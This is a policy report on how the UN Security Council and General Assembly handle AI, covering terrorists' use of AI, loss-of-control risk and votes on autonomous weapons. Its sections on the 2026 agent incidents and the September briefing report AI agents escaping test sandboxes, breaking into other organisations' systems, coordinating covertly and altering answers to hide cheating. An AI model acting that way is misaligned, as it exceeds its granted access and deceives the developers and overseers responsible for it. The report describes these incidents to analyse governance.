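The British deputy prime minister, David Lammy, also mentioned terrorists, but only in passing. The official text of his speech, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, lists them among the people who now carry "superhuman expertise" on their phones. He worried mainly about novel chemical and biological weapons, disinformation, and wars that start by miscalculation.

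Russia's delegate questioned whether the Council should discuss AI at all. He argued that Western states hold too many of its fifteen seats and could use the Council to protect their technological lead. He wanted larger bodies to handle the subject, and he complained that most developing countries had not been invited to the AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. The argument suits Russia, whose veto applies to resolutions but not to discussions. Some of its other supporters have no such interest. Brazil's delegate, for example, said in the same debate that the General Assembly was the right place to make international rules on AI.

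### What can a speech prove?

A speech shows only what a government was willing to say in public to a particular audience at the time. Somalia's president evidently thought that complaining about digital colonialism in New York would help his country, or at least not harm it. We cannot tell from the speech whether he would spend additional money on a data centre or on drone jammers.

Omissions are harder to interpret. The Council holds separate meetings on Somalia, where the Somali government can discuss al-Shabaab at length, so it has less need to do so in a debate on AI. South Korea's questions also steered speakers towards responsible use and military AI. But all the speakers had the same questions, and Todd and Martínez-Acha still mentioned extremists.

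What a government tells the Council also depends on who gives the speech. Pakistan sent its defence minister, who might be expected to talk about missiles; a technology minister would probably have given a different speech. Al-Zubaidi spoke for Yemen but also led a movement for an independent south, and he closed by appealing for his people's right to self-determination. His audience could reasonably have wondered whether he was presenting the priorities of Yemen's government or those of his movement.

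A table of mentions also gives every mention equal weight. Martínez-Acha's whole passage on extremists and Lammy's single-word mention of terrorists both count as "Yes". A minister can condemn terrorists' use of AI without paying for anything, offending anyone or changing a law. Votes, funding and sponsorship require more commitment from a government, so they are better evidence of what it wants. Speeches are most useful when a government says something we would not have expected from its circumstances, as Somalia's did.

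### The agent incidents of 2026

The Council's next high-level meeting on AI followed a series of incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a group of agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them away from real computers. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-weight models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.

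The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been involved in a separate incident in May at RubyGems, a public library of software code. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. On the day the Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

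The agents clearly acted against their instructions. It is more doubtful that this amounted to loss of control, since the actions Hugging Face counted ended after five days, though that is a long time for a company not to be in charge of its own test.

The incidents also weaken one reason for governments in poorer countries to ignore the subject. By Ayoob's definition of security, AI that misbehaves only inside its developer's data centre hardly matters to Somalia or Niger, but an agent that can enter a foreign government's database might. A ministry with few security staff would also take longer to notice the intrusion.

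### The briefing of September 2026

France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026. France argued that AI safety was a matter of international security, and therefore the Council's business, because AI puts dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry within reach of more people.

Bengio, by then co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control, much as he had the year before. This time he could cite events, saying that the agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them,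 and licences for frontier AI.

Bengio also harshly criticized the companies whose chief executives were briefing the Council alongside him. The companies say competition forces them to keep going, and had said they would slow down if they could. Bengio replied, "The race is not a law of nature." In his view, the companies can slow down.

Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can monitor them and keep them safe. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had given a model its highest rating for cyber risk and gone ahead with plans to release it under stronger safeguards, so the effect of Altman's standard depends heavily on what counts as strong evidence. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, fast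 reporting of incidents, and secure channels through which governments and operators of essential services could warn each other. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the two main dangers were misuse, above all to make biological weapons, and AI that advances faster than its developers can control it. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that would let states test frontier models and check that others were keeping their promises.

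The fourth briefer, Clément Delangue, runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into. All four briefers told the Council that the speed of AI development creates risks and is hard to regulate, according to the Chinese-language Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).

The permanent members had heard a year of bad news since the last debate. The table compares what they said on the two occasions.

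| Permanent member | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Rejected central control by international bodies; dismissed existential risk | Said rapid progress was no reason to pause; opposed any drift towards global governance |
| China | Wanted the UN at the centre, technology for poorer countries, and action on terrorists' use of AI | Gave development and security equal weight; called for shared global governance |
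| Russia | Said the Council was the wrong forum | Wanted people to control AI, with each state deciding how; talks only between governments and by consensus |
| United Kingdom | Stressed resilience; warned of chemical and biological weapons | Wanted safe AI, open companies and better protection against AI accidents |
| France | Wanted human control of weapons and inclusive global rules | Said AI's abilities must not outrun people's ability to control them; wanted common rules under the UN |

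Britain and France moved closest to the briefers' position. Britain's foreign secretary, Miliband, said that countries would get the full benefits of AI only if it was regulated, whereas Lammy had spoken mostly of learning to live with the technology. The American position barely changed. Kratsios, again speaking for the United States, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summed up the meeting as an American rejection of international controls and a Chinese call for shared governance.

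However, the United States and China are not simple opposites on this. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke in broad terms about unity and using AI for good, which commits China to very little. The United States did not reject every agreement, and it reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents the same week. Russia's formula would let each state decide how to control its own AI. Any government that dislikes foreign inspectors could support that, whether or not it faces an insurgency.

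Pakistan, Somalia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Colombia, four of the countries that suffer most from terrorism, all held elected seats at the time. 尚 and 谭 give the position of each permanent member but of none of the ten elected ones. One news report is a small sample, but it illustrates a problem for smaller states, whose statements may go unreported even when they hold a seat.

尚 and 谭 mention no resolution or statement from the meeting either. Without one, nobody at the UN has to report back to the Council. Twelve days earlier, the Council had met on terrorism with a presidential statement ready for adoption, its first on the subject in five years, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

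### AI in the General Debate

The briefing took place during the General Debate, the yearly week of speeches by national leaders in the General Assembly. The Center on International Cooperation reports that speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in 2026. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it. The UN's summary of the speeches lists control, accountability and fair access as the main themes. Days before the session, Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and growing inequality.

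The count includes anyone who used the term, whatever they meant by it. One of the 128 could have asked for help with AI in schools and another for a ban on autonomous weapons. The count still shows that AI is no longer a specialist subject at the UN. The rise is too widespread for internal threats to explain, since most governments are not fighting an insurgency.

The larger powers disagreed in their speeches to the UN General Assembly as much as they had in the Council. Trump said that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and meant to encourage the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Guterres wanted countries to work towards a shared framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

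President Macron of France said that every region should have its own computing power and language models, and the means to inspect the systems it uses, so that it would not depend on a handful of private companies. African ministers had asked for much the same in April. France has nuclear weapons, a permanent seat on the Council and one of Europe's leading AI companies, so poverty and insurgents cannot explain its request. Rich countries also worry about running their governments on technology that someone else owns.

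## Why does the UN have more machinery for terrorists' use of AI than for loss of control?

The Security Council had a committee, an expert staff and binding rules on terrorism long before chatbots became popular, so its members could add AI to that work without creating anything new. The Council had nothing similar for loss of control. The United States led the effort to set up the terrorism bodies after the attacks of 11 September 2001. India, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Algeria later influenced which technologies these bodies dealt with, but they concentrated on the internet, drones and digital payments rather than AI.

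### Binding duties since 2001

The Council adopted resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington. According to Security Council Report's *December 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), its main provisions require every state to make terrorist acts a crime, suppress terrorist financing, stop terrorists from crossing its borders, and prosecute those involved. The key paragraphs begin "Decides that all States shall". The Council adopted them under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose obligations in response to a threat to the peace, so they bind every member state. They have no end date.

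The resolution also created the Counter-Terrorism Committee, on which all fifteen Council members sit, and called on every state to report to it. In 2004 the Council gave the committee a permanent expert staff, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), which visits countries and recommends changes. Uruguay's delegate told the General Assembly in July 2026 that the country had received visits in 2012, 2014 and 2017 and was planning another for 2027, according to a United Nations transcript.

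Resolution 1373 already covers some of what terrorists now do with AI. It obliges states to suppress recruitment by terrorist groups, by any means, which includes chatbots. It also "calls upon" states, without obliging them, to share information on the "use of communications technologies by terrorist groups". That request made technology part of the committee's work from the start. A diplomat who wants CTED to look at AI-made sermons therefore doesn't need a new mandate from the Council.

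The Council also hears about AI through regular reports, without anyone having to call a special meeting on it. The Secretary-General reports on the Islamic State twice a year, and the official who presented the twenty-third report in August 2026 said that terrorist groups were exploiting advances in AI (United Nations, 2026).

The General Assembly has its own Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy, which it adopted in 2006 and reviews every two or three years. In 2017 it created the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, which runs training and other projects. According to Just Security's *After a Failed U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Review* (2026), the office's regular budget has since grown nearly sevenfold, but the office has not shown what its programmes achieve.

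### How India, the UAE and Algeria added new technology

Elected members usually chair the Council's committees and so have a chance to choose a theme. India chaired the Counter-Terrorism Committee in 2022 and hosted a special meeting in Mumbai and New Delhi that October. It covered the internet and social media, new payment technologies, and drones, according to NE Herald's *Security Council examines rising terrorism threat globally*. India had its own reasons for raising these subjects. The gunmen who attacked Mumbai in 2008 took instructions by phone from handlers in Pakistan, and in 2021 drones dropped explosives on an Indian air force base in Jammu.

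The committee adopted a text, now called the Delhi Declaration, on stopping terrorists from using new technology. India then used its Council presidency that December to obtain a presidential statement in which the Council welcomed the declaration. In the same statement, the Council asked the committee to consider writing "non-binding" guiding principles, ThePrint reported.

In December 2023, under the UAE's chairmanship, the committee agreed the principles on drones now called the Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles. The Houthis had attacked Abu Dhabi with drones and missiles in January 2022, killing three people. The UAE Mission to the UN also saw technology as useful to governments, calling it a "double-edged sword" and pointing out that UN investigators had used AI to analyse material on the Islamic State's crimes.

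The Algeria Guiding Principles followed in January 2025 and deal with new financial technology. Algeria has campaigned for years against paying ransoms to terrorists, so terrorist financing was a natural subject for it.

| Text | Adopted by | Technology covered | Does it bind states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 (2001) | Security Council | Communications technology, in one paragraph | Yes, except where it only "calls upon" states |
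| Delhi Declaration (2022) | Counter-Terrorism Committee | Internet, payment technology, drones | No |
| Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles (2023) | Counter-Terrorism Committee | Drones | No |
| Algeria Guiding Principles (2025) | Counter-Terrorism Committee | Financial technology | No |
| Ninth review of the Strategy (2026) | General Assembly | AI, 3D printing, virtual assets, drones | No |
| Statement of 11 September 2026 | Security Council | Internet and drones; AI in some accounts | No |

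Non-binding guidance can still have some effect. CTED's experts can ask about drones when they visit a country, and in July 2026 African ministers told the African Union's staff to build on the Algeria principles when writing a framework for the continent.

These texts are good evidence that governments outside the permanent five can choose what the UN's terrorism bodies work on. They are weaker evidence about internal threats, because the attacks that India and the UAE had in mind came mostly from across a border. The three governments also chose technologies that armed groups were already using.

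### AI in the 2026 review of the Strategy

The General Assembly adopted the ninth review of the UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy on 1 July 2026 by 140 votes to 3, with Argentina, Israel and the United States against. The review calls on states to consider measures against terrorists' use of new technologies, such as AI, 3D printing, virtual assets and drones, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*. Because the review only asks states to consider measures, a government could comply without adopting any.

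The Strategy's reference to AI is also at least three years old and may predate ChatGPT. The Assembly repeated its 2023 text, dropping only two paragraphs on COVID-19, and the last substantial revision was in 2021, according to Just Security. Governments had proposed changes to nearly all of the Strategy's 180 paragraphs and suggested 30 new ones, on subjects from border security to gaming, but could not agree on even a few.

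During these talks, the United States circulated its own, much shorter draft on 8 June. According to Ben Saul, the UN's independent expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, the draft removed references to privacy, surveillance, gender and human rights, but kept and in places widened the provisions on AI, terrorist financing and biometrics (*A House Divided*, 2026). So the United States, which rejects international control of AI, was willing to have the UN say more about AI when the subject was terrorism.

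Saul lists the United States, Russia, the European Union and the Organization of Islamic Cooperation among the most active participants in the negotiations, along with Mexico, Canada and Australia. African and Asian states were "comparatively less engaged", although Africa suffers most from terrorism. This is some evidence against the hypothesis that governments under attack drive the UN's agenda. The timetable may partly explain the lower engagement, since delegations had little time to consult their capitals and a small mission would have struggled to follow talks on so many paragraphs. Morocco and Finland coordinated the negotiations, so Africa did have a prominent role.

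In the debate on the vote, Malaysia's delegate gave one of the fuller warnings about AI, mentioning propaganda, recruitment and automated attack planning. Uruguay's delegate also raised the misuse of AI. Neither country faces a major insurgency. Morocco's ambassador spoke of military-grade drones in at least nine African countries. According to the United Nations summary, Kenya and Zimbabwe talked about local grievances, organised crime and armed groups' ability to run territory. Kenya's pledge of $1.3 million for the counter-terrorism office's work in Nairobi is stronger evidence of its priorities than a speech.

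### The Council's statement of 11 September 2026

France, a permanent member of the Security Council, chose the theme of the Council's meeting for the twenty-fifth anniversary of the September 11 attacks. France held the presidency in September 2026 and called the meeting. Its ambassador, Bonnafont, told reporters beforehand that the meeting would emphasise how new technologies affect terrorism and the fight against it (United Nations transcript, 2026).

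News reports differ on what kind of statement the Council adopted. Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) and Channel Africa call it a presidential statement. Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones*, a report from the Indian news agency IANS, calls it a press statement. Only a presidential statement becomes an official Council document, though neither kind is binding. A presidential statement is more likely, because a UN News report carried by Global Issues had announced that morning that members were about to adopt one.

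The accounts of the wording differ too. Xinhua's summary mentions the internet, other communications technologies and drones, but does not name AI. IANS quotes a passage that calls for an effective system against terrorists' use of new technologies and names AI along with drones, satellites and social media. The two agencies may have worked from different texts. Under either version, the Council did not create a new duty or body for AI.

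UN News also described the statement France obtained in 2026 as the Council's first on terrorism in five years. Unless UN News meant a narrower kind of statement, that is wrong, because two governments from the Global South had already obtained one. In December 2022 the Council adopted the statement India wanted, and the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Presidential Statement* (2025) records another from January 2025, when Algeria held the presidency.

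Two of the countries that suffer most from terrorism spoke at the September meeting. The Congolese delegate described murders and kidnappings by the Allied Democratic Forces and complained that states had no common definition of terrorism. Pakistan's ambassador said terrorists had killed 90,000 Pakistanis and that existing sanctions were not enough. In Channel Africa's report, neither discusses AI, although the chair had asked for attention to technology. A short news report leaves out most of a speech, but one would expect these remarks from governments whose main problem is the killing.

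### What the Council lacks on loss of control

The table compares the Council's arrangements for the two dangers.

| | Terrorism, including terrorists' use of AI | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties | Resolution 1373 and later resolutions | None |
| Committee | Counter-Terrorism Committee | None |
| Expert staff | CTED | None |
| Regular reports to the Council | Yes, including two a year on the Islamic State | None |
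| Agreed definition | None | None |

Governments have argued for decades about who counts as a terrorist, and they still have no treaty definition. Resolution 1373 works without one because each government defines terrorism in its own law, though this also leaves room for abuse. The lack of an agreed definition of loss of control therefore can't explain why the Security Council has done so little about it. The Council could ask states to report serious AI incidents before they agree on exactly what loss of control means, as it did with terrorism, though the reports would be hard to compare.

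A bigger obstacle is that the Council was built to deal with someone's conduct. In *Aware but Unwired*, the Center on International Cooperation at New York University argues that the Council's methods suit identifiable actors whose acts can be traced to them. The Council can put al-Shabaab's leaders on a sanctions list. But an AI agent that breaks into a computer system against its developer's instructions has no bank account to freeze, and the developer may not have broken any international rule.

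The Center found five practical gaps in how the Council deals with AI:

- It has no structured way to get technical expertise on the risks.
- It does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries.
- Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for harm that involves AI.
- It has not worked out when AI could amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the Charter, the finding that opens the way to binding measures.
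- It has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and monitoring sanctions.

In the preamble to Resolution 1373, the Security Council stated that the attacks of 11 September 2001, "like any act of international terrorism", were a threat to international peace and security. It therefore did not have to argue the point again each time terrorists adopted a new tool. The Council has made no comparable finding about AI that escapes human control.

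The Center thinks a dedicated AI body is unrealistic for now because the permanent members do not agree on one. It recommends regular briefings on AI, more attention to AI in country discussions, and better use of the Council's existing experts. This advice is sensible, but most of it would help with dangers the Council already handles. For example, experts who monitor sanctions on armed groups could add a chapter on AI propaganda to their reports. No sanctions experts are assigned to examine a model that hides its actions from its developer, so regular briefings are the only proposal that would clearly help with loss of control.

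Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a wider range of technologies, including cyber operations. It describes the Council's involvement as "limited, fragmented, and politically contested". Like the Center, Security Council Report looks for ways the Council could act through subjects already on its agenda, and sees that technology can improve analysis as well as create danger. The organization published another study in September 2026, which covers only AI.

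Parts of the UN do pay attention to loss of control. The General Assembly has created a scientific panel on AI, whose members examined the agent incidents of 2026. But the Security Council has no regular way to use the panel's work, and the Assembly cannot impose duties like those in resolution 1373.

### Who is responsible for the difference?

The order of events is strong evidence against the idea that insurgencies in the Global South produced this imbalance. The United States pushed resolution 1373 through the Security Council after an attack on its own territory, more than a decade before jihadists seized northern Mali. Colombia, then an elected member, was fighting the FARC and voted for the resolution, but so did every other member, including Norway.

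The United States still has influence over CTED. It is the penholder for CTED's mandate, meaning that it leads the drafting, according to The Global Observatory's *CTED's Mandate Renewal* (2025). But it cannot dictate the terms, and elected members helped shape the latest extension. In December 2025 the United States wanted to extend the mandate only until March 2028, while the other fourteen Council members wanted the usual four years. Thirteen of them formally objected to the American draft, and Pakistan later backed them. According to Security Council Report (2025), the Council settled on January 2029 and adopted the extension unanimously. The dispute was only about how long CTED should continue, and nobody proposed closing it.

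Major powers also find terrorism an easy subject. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said in September 2026 that condemning it was one of the few things the Council does together. China made the governance of new technologies one of its main points at the August meeting on terrorism, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs named AI and drones among the tools terrorists exploit. India's ambassador told the General Assembly in July that counter-terrorism "must remain above politics" (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Adoption of the Ninth Review of the United Nations Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*).

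Governments agree more easily on counterterrorism rules because these constrain the Security Council's permanent members very little. Laws against terrorist financing mostly create work for police forces and banks, and the major powers already had such laws or wanted them. Rules on loss of control would apply to a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, and might require them to let foreign inspectors examine their most valuable models. Both countries can veto a binding resolution. Niger has no veto, and no African government appears to have tried to stop such a resolution.

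The size of the shock also mattered. Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in one morning, and the Council responded within three weeks. OpenAI's agents broke into a company's systems in July 2026 without any reported deaths, and the Council held a briefing ten weeks later. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), Barrot, the French foreign minister, calls that briefing the first step in an "irreversible" effort at regulation that will take time. If an AI system had killed thousands of people, the permanent members might have moved much faster, regardless of what the governments of Mali or Somalia thought.

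If India, the UAE and Algeria had never taken an interest, the committee and CTED would still exist and their mandate would still cover terrorists' use of AI, but guidance on drones and digital payments might have come later or looked different. The binding duties would probably not exist without American support in 2001. The three governments influenced the work of an institution that a major power had built, which is a smaller achievement than creating it but more than most elected members manage.

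Global South governments' interest in terrorism doesn't seem to have crowded out loss of control. France held the terrorism meeting and the frontier AI briefing within twelve days of each other, but the briefing lacked agreement among the Security Council's permanent members on what to do next.

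## How do governments fighting insurgencies vote on autonomous weapons and military AI?

Governments fighting insurgencies, like governments at peace, mostly vote for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. India, Mali and Niger opposed the first of these resolutions in the General Assembly's First Committee in November 2023. A year later, Mali and Niger supported the next one and India abstained. Russia and the United States have done far more than any of these three to delay binding rules.

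Votes are usually better evidence of a government's position than speeches, but these votes are weaker evidence than most because the resolutions are not binding. A state that votes yes can still buy or build any weapon it likes.

### The results since 2023

Austria put forward the 2023 resolution with 42 co-sponsors, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). In it, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments, the Red Cross, scientists and campaigners, and to write a report. In its 2025 resolution, the Assembly went further and called on negotiators in Geneva to finish the elements of a possible agreement, with a view to future negotiations, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups.

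In 2024 the Assembly began a separate series of resolutions on AI in the military domain, starting with 79/239, which deals mainly with uses other than autonomous weapons. For example, an army might use AI to sort intelligence or plan supplies.

The table gives yes votes, no votes and abstentions, in that order. The 2025 figures come from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. The 2026 result comes from *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026), on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

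| Resolution | First Committee | Full General Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | 163–5–9 | Sent on by the committee in October |
| Military AI, 2024 | 165–2–6 | Adopted as resolution 79/239 |
| Military AI, 2025 | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 |

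The five opponents in October 2026 were the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus. The United States had voted for the 2023 and 2024 texts under President Biden.

### Ten governments with insurgencies

The next table compares the votes of ten governments that fight insurgents with those of the three largest military powers on two UN General Assembly resolutions, both titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023 and 2024). The Philippines is included because its army has fought communist and Islamist rebels for decades.

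| State | December 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia | Did not vote | Yes |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes |
| Mali | No | Yes |
| Niger | Abstained | Yes |
| Burkina Faso | Yes | Yes |
| DR Congo | Did not vote | Yes |
| India | No | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Yes | Yes |
| Philippines | Yes | Yes |
| Colombia | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | No | No |
| China | Abstained | Abstained |

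In December 2024, nine of the ten governments fighting insurgencies voted yes. This was the same share, 90 per cent, as among all 184 states that voted, so whether a government was fighting insurgents did not help predict its vote. Zambia, which is at peace, voted yes both times.

The 2023 result is less clear. Only five of the eight governments that voted were in favour, compared with 91 per cent of all states voting, but eight is a small number and the difference comes entirely from India, Mali and Niger. Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were among 26 states that did not vote. The vote took place three days before Christmas, so missing it is weak evidence of what either government wanted.

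### Why did India, Mali and Niger vote no?

All three voted against the text in committee on 1 November 2023, along with Russia and Belarus, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). But Niger abstained when the full Assembly voted seven weeks later.

Mali may have voted as it did to align with Russia. Russian mercenaries had fought beside its army since late 2021, and in February 2023 Mali was one of only seven states to vote against a resolution demanding that Russia leave Ukraine. David's theory of alignment would predict such votes from a junta that relies on Russia to stay in power.

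But Eritrea and Nicaragua, which had also sided with Russia over Ukraine, supported the autonomous weapons text in December 2023. So did Burkina Faso, whose junta is close to Russia. A year later Mali voted yes and Russia voted no, although Russian troops were still fighting for Mali. If Russia was seeking votes on this subject, it won few and soon lost Mali's.

Alignment with Russia explains Niger's votes even less well. General Tchiani seized power in July 2023, and Russian military instructors did not arrive until April 2024. His government may have been courting Russia when it voted no, but it moved away from Russia's position as Russian help increased, the opposite of what one would expect if it were voting in return for that help.

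India's vote probably has more to do with keeping its options open on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch lists India among the countries investing heavily in military AI, along with China, Iran, Israel and Turkey. India has also long argued that autonomous weapons should be discussed under the weapons convention in Geneva, where any member can block a decision. In a United Nations transcript of the 2023 committee debate, a speaker made a similar case, saying the resolution would only divide the discussion.

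India may have changed its vote to an abstention in 2024 because the text was weaker. Stop Killer Robots complained that year that a few highly militarised states had succeeded in narrowing the resolution. The narrower text could also have made it easier for Mali and Niger to vote yes.

A wish to keep their drones does not seem to explain why the Sahelian juntas split in the December 2023 vote. Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso have all bought Turkish Bayraktar drones, which pilots fly from the ground. Protecting them should have led all three to vote the same way, but Burkina Faso voted yes.

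Fear of armed groups is the weakest explanation for the no votes. The 2023 text expressed concern about "proliferation, including to non-State actors", so a government worried about insurgents' weapons had a reason to support it. But a government losing a war might oppose limits because it wants every weapon it can get. Since fear of insurgents could explain either vote, it doesn't help predict how a government will vote.

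There is little evidence of why Mali and Niger voted as they did. India is among the 17 delegations that explained their votes, but Mali and Niger are not, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2023*. Alignment with Russia explains Mali's vote best, though not well, and Niger's vote may reflect only that its new government had not settled its policy.

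### Foreign enemies and votes

Rivalry between states explains some of the votes better than insurgency does. India and Pakistan both fight insurgents at home, yet Pakistan voted yes in both years and India did not vote yes in either. India is richer and has a large technology industry, which would give it an advantage in an arms race with Pakistan, so Pakistan has more to gain than India from rules that bind both countries.

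In its *Statement by Pakistan at the General Debate of the First Committee*, the Pakistan Mission to the UN in Geneva complains of generous supplies of arms and new technology to "the largest state in the region". The statement calls for guardrails on the military use of new technologies and does not mention armed groups.

In Eastern Europe, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all voted yes in December 2023 and abstained a year later. Ukraine is fighting Russia and relies heavily on drones, and the other five fear that Russia could attack them next. All six had a clear reason to avoid committing to limits, even though Russia opposed the same text.

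Security priorities seem to have changed votes, but the clearest change came from European governments that feared invasion. No comparable group of governments fighting insurgents moved together in that direction.

### Two arguments for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty often argue that powerful armies will use autonomous weapons against weaker states. A government that risks none of its own soldiers may find it easier to start a war. Supporters also argue that the weapons will become cheap enough for armed groups to buy, copy or steal.

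A ban on using autonomous weapons would protect weaker states from powerful armies, provided those armies accepted it. It would do less about armed groups, which do not sign treaties, so governments worried about JNIM or al-Shabaab would also need controls on sales, stockpiles and components.

Both arguments appear in a single sentence of the UN General Assembly's resolutions. In 2023 the sentence covered an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of weapons to non-State actors. By 2025 the drafters had added "unauthorized recipients" alongside non-State actors. The concern about armed groups is therefore well established in the text, but it takes up only a few words. Because the draft is Austria's, the phrase is weak evidence that governments fighting insurgencies put the issue on the agenda. In the Security Council debate of September 2025, Guyana, a country at peace,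 also argued the case about armed groups more fully than Algeria or Pakistan.

Governments at three regional meetings have called for a legally binding treaty. Latin American and Caribbean governments did so in the Belén Communiqué, issued in Costa Rica in February 2023. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) followed with a declaration in Trinidad that September, and West African governments with a communiqué from Freetown in April 2024.

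Barbados and Nigeria face very different internal threats. If their regions want the same treaty, a shared interest in restraining stronger states explains it more simply than fear of insurgents does. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, three of the governments under the heaviest attack, had also already announced in January 2024 that they were leaving the West African bloc.

### AI in the military domain

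Only North Korea and Russia voted against the first resolution on military AI in committee in 2024, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained, according to the United Nations. None of the ten governments in the table above voted against it or abstained.

These governments had good reasons to support the text, which encourages states to help developing countries voluntarily and to share what they have learned about military AI. A poor government gives up nothing by voting for it and may receive training, so the vote fits the interest in access that African governments express elsewhere.

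Ethiopia's abstention stands out because its army has used armed drones against rebels. Ethiopia may have abstained to keep such weapons, but a government with that aim would be more likely to object to the autonomous weapons resolution, which Ethiopia voted for a few weeks later.

In 2025 the United States changed its vote to no, joining Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the United States as calling the text a step down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The resolution only arranged a three-day exchange of views in 2026, with a summary for the next Assembly. Burundi has faced rebels and a coup attempt, but it did not explain its vote, so its reason is unclear.

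A 2025 resolution on the risks of AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons had much narrower support. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France and Russia had asked for separate votes on it or on parts of it.

This is the closest the First Committee comes to the catastrophic risks that AI companies plan for. Only about 60 UN members are outside the Group of 77, so at least about half of the 118 votes in favour must have come from the group. Many governments without nuclear weapons will therefore support rules on a remote but catastrophic danger. The vote is easier for them because the rules would restrict other countries' weapons, and for most of them, rules on frontier AI would also restrict other countries' technology.

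The Netherlands and South Korea, which spoke for the military AI resolution in 2025, also started summits outside the UN on responsible military AI. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, about 60 governments, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding plan. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China were not among them.

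### The review conference of November 2026

Governments negotiate on autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

By September 2026, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons had some reason for optimism. Geo News reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons. African members of the convention had called an earlier version that week "a sufficient foundation for negotiations", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The organisation counted 76 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, and 130 that supported a binding agreement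 in general.

The organisation also counted how often delegations spoke when the experts met in March 2026. Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil each spoke ten times or more, and India and Colombia at least five times. It names 25 of the 26 most active delegations, and none of those 25 is African. The African Group made a joint statement, but African governments mostly did not speak individually in the detailed bargaining over wording.

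The review conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. None of these countries faces an insurgency like those in the Sahel, though Mexico has a long and bloody conflict with drug cartels.

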